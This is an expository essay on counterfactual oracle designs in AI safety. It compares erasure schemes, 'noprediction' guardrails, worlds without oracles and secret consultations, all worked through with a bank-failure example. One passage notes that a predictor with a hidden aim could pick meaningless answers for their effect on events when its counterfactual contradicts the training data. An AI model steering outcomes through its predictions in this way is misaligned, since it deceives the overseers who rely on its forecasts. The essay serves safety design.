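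In *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a study of belief in AI predictions, participants read invented predictions that supposedly came from an AI, astrology or a personality test, and rated how valid they seemed. Because every participant read the predictions, the experiment could not measure the effect of an unread one.

In their last study, Naito and Shirado had 201 people make the choice with the two boxes five times, and revealed the AI's prediction after each round. For half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take one box, and for the other half, that they would take both. The predictions' accuracy rose from 51% to 59% because people who kept finding the second box empty became more likely to take both.

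## Which counterfactual worlds remove anticipation

A designer could have the oracle predict a world without anticipation, rather than measure anticipation and correct for it. Erasure already makes the oracle predict an imagined world, the one where nobody reads its answer, and researchers have proposed several others.

To compare these worlds, we can use the bank whose chance of failing rises from 2% to 12% when people learn that the supervisor has consulted an oracle. Suppose that reactions to the question contribute 4 of the 10 percentage points, waiting for the answer contributes 3 and guesses about it contribute 3, and that these effects are additive. An imagined world removes anticipation completely if a well-trained oracle that predicts it answers 2%. But a developer also has to be able to train an oracle on that world, and the answer has to be of some use to a supervisor in the actual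 world.

### Visible and concealed erasure

Under visible erasure, the oracle answers 12%. People stop waiting once they learn that the answer is gone, but by then the investor's capital is already late. If they also react to the missing answer, for example by asking another oracle, the figure changes again. Visible erasure has the advantage of really happening, so the oracle can learn from it.

One entry in Armstrong's 2019 competition hides the erasure from users until the episode is over. The oracle chooses a message and a time to send it within a fixed period, such as a month. An automatic system sends the message at that time unless a random draw erases it. If the message is erased, the users find out only at the end of the period, and then enter the message they wish they had received and the best time to send it. If the oracle chose the same message, its penalty is the square of the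 difference between the two times. If it chose a different one, the penalty is infinite. The message can be a simple alarm, such as a warning to stop a research programme when continuing would be dangerous or no longer worthwhile.

Until the message is due, people are in the same situation whether or not the draw will erase it. They know they have asked, and they have heard nothing yet. Concealment therefore leaves the same amount of anticipation in both worlds. A research team that receives the alarm on day 12 has lived through the same twelve days as the team in the world the oracle predicted. For a team that wants to know when its present course will go wrong, this is better than removing anticipation, because the team will anticipate the message whichever world the oracle predicts.

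This counterfactual is worse for a supervisor who wants to know how the bank would do if left alone. Since nobody learns that the message is never coming, an investor who would have given up waiting after a week may hold back for the whole month. If this raises the effect of waiting from 3 points to 5, the oracle answers 14%.

Silence can also make people too confident. Suppose the oracle always sends an alarm by day 10 if a bank is going to fail that month, and the draw erases 1% of alarms. Depositors who have heard nothing by day 11 should lower their estimate of the bank's risk from 2% to 0.02%. In an erased episode the risk is still 2%, because the draw would have erased any alarm. The oracle then learns from a month in which depositors underestimated the risk about a hundredfold.

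An erasure can be concealed only if the message's absence is normal. If the supervisor publishes a figure on the seventh of every month, a missing figure reveals the erasure.

The same entry describes a way to notice when a counterfactual forecast is no longer useful. An investor trades on a series of share prices predicted by one counterfactual oracle, and the trades gradually make the predictions wrong. The investor learns from a second oracle's delayed message when the remaining predictions have become too inaccurate to use.

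### Blank screens and withheld predictions

When erasures are real, users lose some of their answers. Koen Holtman's design in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids this by erasing answers only in the model that the oracle plans with. In that model, the oracle's screen is always blank. The model starts from the present state of the real world, including the question just asked. The oracle chooses the answer that best fits what happens in the model two time steps later. People in the model therefore know about the question and look at the screen for a reply. For the bank, the oracle should answer 12%, as it would under visible erasure.

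Holtman describes two ways for the oracle to learn how people react to a blank screen, even though the real screen is never blank. One is to go back to occasionally erasing real answers. The other is to use records of people receiving the answer to a different question, since that answer told them no more about the present question than a blank screen would have.

It would tell them nothing about the bank. But the people in those records were not waiting for a forecast about the bank or guessing what it would be, because nobody had asked for one. An oracle that relied on such records would probably answer closer to 2% than to 12%. That answer would be wrong for the world with the blank screen, but roughly what the supervisor wants to know.

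The guardrail designed by Bengio and colleagues uses a similar world, in which the system returns "noprediction" instead of a figure. They treat this as an intervention, which changes only what it causes. The supervisor asks the question before the system replies, so the imagined world still contains both the question and the depositors' knowledge of it.

Their definition also allows another reading. "Noprediction" means that the system releases no prediction for a given query, either because it declines to answer the supervisor or because nobody has submitted the query. The predictor can distinguish these cases only by the context supplied with the query. If the context includes the fact that depositors know of a consultation, the predictor should output 12%. If the context doesn't mention a consultation, the predictor should average over both possibilities, because it does not treat the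 arrival of a query as evidence about the world. For example, if news of a consultation gets out for one in ten banks like this one, the average is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3%. Leaving the consultation out of the query removes most of the effect of anticipation here, but the size of the reduction depends on how common consultations are.

Their measure of risk for the whole system uses a counterfactual world in which every query returns "noprediction". People would still wait for answers on the system's first day, but once they got used to this, they would have no reason to wait and no recent answers on which to base their guesses.

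For training, they suggest that developers create toy situations in which a prediction affects events and add the results to the dataset. Developers could do the same with toy questions that the system refuses to answer. The predictor could then learn how people behave after a refusal, at least when little is at stake.

### Answers that nobody can read and oracles that nobody can build

To stop people in the imagined world from turning to another oracle, Hudson and Treutlein consider a world where nobody can build one. Nobody there asks an oracle anything, waits for its reply or guesses what it will say.

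The drawback is that a world where oracles are impossible is very different from ours. Hudson and Treutlein think that a world without AI systems might still produce useful research on AI alignment, but would not produce good policies for delaying the deployment of advanced AI. In the bank example, the answer is 2% only if removing oracles leaves the rest of the economy unchanged. Hudson and Treutlein also see no way to train on such a world, because erasing an answer at random does not move people into a world where oracles are impossible.

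In the discussion under *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a reader proposed a counterfactual world in which oracles exist but nobody can ever read their predictions. People would then have no reason to build a second oracle, because it would be no more useful than the first. The reader also argued that this world would be more like ours than one without oracles.

Another reader objected that people who got no answer from the first oracle would say "what the heck" and build one that worked. This reader then added that the objection applies if one particular oracle gives no answers but not if all oracles give none, and that supposing none do would require something like a logical counterfactual. A logical counterfactual is a supposition that contradicts logic or mathematics, such as that a correct program has a different output from the one it must have. The first reader replied that the unreadability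 could instead be something like a law of nature, just as Hudson and Treutlein's world has something like a law against oracles.

This reply seems to deal with rebuilding, provided that people in the imagined world know the law. They then have no reason to wait for an answer and little reason to guess one. They also avoid the frustration that Armstrong, in the discussion of *Oracle paper*, expected in users who repeatedly lose answers. People who don't know the law will wait, guess and try other oracles until they have failed often enough to see a pattern.

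The law does not remove the effect of the question, so the oracle would answer 6% for the bank. The law may even increase that effect, since depositors would wonder why the supervisor was questioning a machine that could never reply, when a sensible supervisor in that world would not ask at all.

Both proposals also have to specify what counts as an oracle. Hudson and Treutlein point out that many existing systems make predictions, that some of those predictions have been self-fulfilling, and that people can produce the same effect without machines, as in an asset bubble. If nobody could read any forecast, the bank would have to decide whom to lend to without credit scores. If the law covered only the most advanced AI, people would consult the best system it didn't cover and anticipate that system's answers instead.

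The closest real substitute for either world is data from before oracles existed. The banks in those records failed or survived without anyone consulting an oracle about them, but many of them had customers who could not move their money by phone.

### Replacing the answer or fixing the guesses

When the oracle is removed from the imagined world, people there try to replace it. Hudson and Treutlein suggest giving them a simpler oracle that reports a fixed set of probabilities. The real oracle then predicts what happens when people receive the simpler oracle's answer. These people already have an answer, so they have less reason to ask again. The real oracle also cannot steer towards a self-consistent answer of its own.

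The result depends on the substitute. In the toy economy, the company due to earn 6 earns 4.2 if the simpler oracle forecasts 0, and 11.7 if it forecasts 12.5, the average for all 26 companies. The real oracle would therefore answer 4.2 or 11.7, depending on a choice that has nothing to do with the company. Hudson and Treutlein note that letting the real oracle influence this choice would be risky.

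The substitute also leaves the effects of asking and waiting in place, unless people know that it gives every bank the same 2% and so have no reason to wait for it. People who mistake it for the real oracle will wait for its answer and trust it.

A developer could train on this world by publishing the simpler oracle's figure in a random 1% of episodes and scoring the real oracle's hidden answer against the outcome. This would be a kind of concealed erasure in which people received a placebo. The developer would also be telling depositors in a failing bank that its risk was 2%.

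A designer could also erase the answer as usual but stipulate what people guess. In the earlier model, where people give a guess half the weight of a published forecast, fixing the guess for the same company at 6 would keep the oracle's answer at 6.9 however often it retrained. Otherwise the answer would rise to 7.29 as people learned from the oracle's answers. Fixing the guess also helps with the sound bank that has two self-consistent answers. If the designer stipulates that depositors guess 2%, they stay calm, and 2% is the only correct answer.

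But fixing a guess does not remove its effect. In the toy economy, a guess has no effect only if it is half of the undisturbed profit, which for this company is 3. To choose that guess, the designer would already have to know the undisturbed profit that the oracle is supposed to predict. Choosing a suitable guess is easier when people react only above a threshold, because any guess below 30% leaves the depositors calm.

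For the bank whose figure rises from 2% to 12%, a harmless fixed guess would lower the 12% to 9%. A developer could not easily train on a world where the guess is fixed, because real people change their guesses as they read the oracle's other answers.

### Hiding the question or removing it

If nobody knows that the oracle has run and nobody reads its answer, the bank's chance of failing is 2%. This world is easy to create, unlike the world without oracles, but the developer has to be careful about the order of events.

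Suppose the developer decides in advance which consultations to keep secret and trains the oracle only on those. The oracle may be able to tell from its inputs, such as news reports, that a later consultation is public. It has never been scored on a public consultation, so its training doesn't determine whether it will answer 2% or 12%.

The solution is for the oracle to answer before anyone announces the question, as in the experiment with four groups of companies. A draw then decides what happens. In a small share of cases, the question stays secret, the system erases the answer, and the oracle receives a score. In all other cases, the supervisor announces the question and reads the answer, and the oracle's reward is zero. If H is the event that the question stays hidden, the reward is

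R = I_H · I_E · S(F, o)

and the oracle's best answer is E(F | E, H), which is 2% for the bank. The oracle gives this answer in public consultations too, because it cannot know how the draw will turn out.

Like that experiment, this design cannot hide the consultation from a supervisor who typed in the question, or stop people from suspecting that one took place. Asking questions on an automatic schedule could hide it from the supervisor too, but would rule out urgent questions.

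A developer can avoid the need for secrecy by having the oracle predict a world where nobody asks the question. Data about that world are plentiful, because most banks fail or survive without anyone consulting an oracle about them. The developer can ask the oracle about a past month, giving it only information that was available at the start of that month. Because the month is already over, neither the question nor the answer can affect what happened.

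The banks people ask about may differ from the banks they don't ask about. In the earlier example, the supervisor rarely asks about sound banks. Just over 50% of the banks it asks about would fail even if depositors never heard of the question, compared with about 1% of the others. The supervisor needs the first figure, but an oracle that looks only at banks nobody asked about would give the second.

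The oracle therefore has to treat the question as evidence about the bank while removing the question's effects. The twin network of Everitt and colleagues could represent this if its two halves diverged when the question is asked, rather than only when the answer is read. Both halves would include the bank's accounts and whatever had worried the supervisor, but the supervisor would ask the oracle in only one half, and the oracle's score would depend on the other. The oracle can learn this from past cases only if its inputs include what worried the supervisor. If the worry came from an unrecorded confidential phone call, the oracle would underestimate the risk.

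A correct 2% helps the supervisor decide whether the bank was sound before the consultation, and so whether to reassure depositors. But 12% is more useful if the news is already out and the supervisor has to decide how much emergency cash to prepare. This is a practical version of Heitzig's objection that someone who has asked and read the answer is not in the world it describes.

### Imagined worlds that contradict the data

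Some imagined worlds are so unlike the real one that a question about them has no definite answer. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) suggest asking a predictor what would happen if its output did not affect the world, for example because someone deleted it immediately. They warn that this fails if the hypothetical is inconsistent with the predictor's training data.

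The reason is the definition of conditional probability. The probability of failure in an imagined world A is

P(failure | A) = P(failure and A) / P(A)

If the data rule out A, both probabilities on the right are zero, and zero divided by zero is undefined. Suppose training checks an answer by multiplying it by P(A) and comparing the result with P(failure and A). Every answer then passes, whether it is 2% or 99%, because any number times zero is zero. The answer may therefore be meaningless, and a predictor with a hidden aim could choose one for its effect on events without penalty. One suggested additional safeguard is to have a second copy of the predictor judge whether releasing the answer would cause harm.

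This problem does not affect ordinary erasure, because the designer chooses its probability, such as 1%. It also need not affect a world where nobody asks about the bank today, since a dataset that ends yesterday cannot contradict that. But a dataset that records people reading oracles' answers contradicts a world where nobody can read them or where oracles cannot exist.

A world can also be consistent with the data but too improbable to be useful. In the 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues, the dataset records most documents as claims that somebody made, not as established facts. Reports about oracles would not strictly rule out a world without them, because all the reports could be false. If the predictor assumes that there are no oracles, the most likely explanation for the reports may be an enormous hoax. Its answer about the bank would be well defined, but would describe a bank in a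 world where thousands of people had made up the oracles.

Interventions avoid this problem because the predictor doesn't need to explain how the change came about. But an intervention must be made at a definite place in the causal model. Making the system return no prediction meets this requirement, but making oracles impossible might require changes to physics or to the whole history of computing.

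Even then, the data may contain nothing similar to the imagined world. Bengio and colleagues require the predictor to assume that the causal mechanisms behind future events also operated in the past. This assumption helps predict what happens at a bank that nobody has asked about, because its depositors behave much as depositors always have. It is less useful for predicting how people would behave under a law of nature that hides every forecast, since nobody has ever observed such people.

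### The candidates compared

The figures in the table are for the bank at the start of the section and assume a well-trained oracle.

| World that the oracle predicts | Effects it removes | Answer for the bank | Does anyone there consult the predictor? | Can developers train on it? | Usefulness in the real world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible erasure | Answer | 12% | Yes | Yes | Good if news of the question is already out |
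| Erasure concealed until the end | Answer and reactions to its erasure | 14% | Yes | Yes | Good for alarms, poor for judging the bank if left alone |
| Screen always blank | Answer | 12% | Yes | Partly, from real erasures or answers to other questions | Same as visible erasure, but users can keep all their answers |
| "Noprediction" by intervention | Answer | 12%, or about 3% if the query omits the consultation | Depends on the context | Partly, from toy cases | Good for judging whether releasing a figure is harmful |
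| Nobody can read any oracle's answer, and people know it | Answer, waiting and most guesses | 6% | Only if somebody asks without hope of a reply | No | Limited, because people there live under a strange law |
| Oracles cannot exist | All four | 2% if nothing else changes | No | No, but old records come close | Poor for questions that involve AI |
| Simpler oracle instead | Real oracle's answer | Depends on the substitute | They consult the substitute | Yes, but it may require deception | Depends on the substitute |
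| Guesses fixed by intervention | Answer and feedback from guesses | 9% if the guess is harmless | Yes | Not with people who keep learning | Good for studying the effect of guesses |
| Consultation that nobody knows of | All four | 2% | A machine does | Yes, if a machine chooses the questions | Good for judging the bank if left alone |
| Question never asked | All four | 2% | No | Yes, from past cases | Good if the data include the reason for asking |

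### Three conditions that conflict

The secret consultation is the only candidate that removes all four effects while the predictor still runs, and it does so by keeping people ignorant. There is a general reason for this. In any one world, these three conditions conflict:

- Somebody consults the predictor.
- The people who can affect the outcome know about the consultation and reason normally.
- Nobody anticipates the answer.

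A person who reasons normally changes their beliefs when they learn something relevant, delays a decision if better information is worth the wait, and considers what others are likely to do. News of a consultation can affect all three. A depositor may take the question as a sign of trouble, an investor may find the answer worth waiting for, and a treasurer may expect other firms to act on their guesses. If any of them acts differently as a result, somebody has anticipated the answer.

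This argument assumes that the consultation matters to at least one decision. Suppose everybody knows that a machine in a basement forecasts the future of every bank each night and shreds the forecasts before anyone can read them. The questions reveal nothing about any particular bank, there are no answers to wait for, and depositors have no reason to think that others care what the machine predicted. All three conditions could then hold. The conflict therefore depends on the answer or the question mattering to somebody, which is nearly always the case when people consult an oracle about something they want to know.

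Any two of the conditions can hold together. With visible erasure, somebody consults the predictor and people know it, so they anticipate the answer. With a secret consultation, the predictor runs but nobody anticipates its answer, because nobody knows about the consultation. If nobody asks the question and nobody believes that anyone has, people can reason normally without anticipating an answer.

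The secret consultation still faces the conflict. It runs exactly the same computation as a public one, but secrecy changes what people know, and anticipation depends on that. The consultation also has to be kept secret from everyone who can affect the outcome, including the supervisor.

Fixed guesses seem to avoid the conflict in another way, because people know about the consultation but their guesses do not follow the oracle. In the toy economy, however, these people would read a forecast of 6.9 every month and still guess 6, whereas people who reasoned normally would learn from the forecasts. A designer could instead let people guess correctly and stipulate that they ignore their guesses. Ignoring a guess is reasonable for an investor whose guess contains no new information, but not for a depositor who expects others to run on the bank.

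The world where nobody can read an oracle's answer comes closer to satisfying all three conditions, because people who know the law can reason normally without waiting or guessing. It is like the basement machine on a larger scale. But if a supervisor asks about one bank anyway, depositors will wonder why, and some may move their money.

The conflict applies within a single world, so a predictor that people consult in our world can still describe one where nobody consults it. A developer could train two predictors, one on episodes where the question stays secret and one on episodes where people know about it, with the answer erased in both. For the bank, the first would answer 2% and the second 12%. The supervisor would then know the bank's risk without the question's influence, and that asking the question had added ten percentage points.
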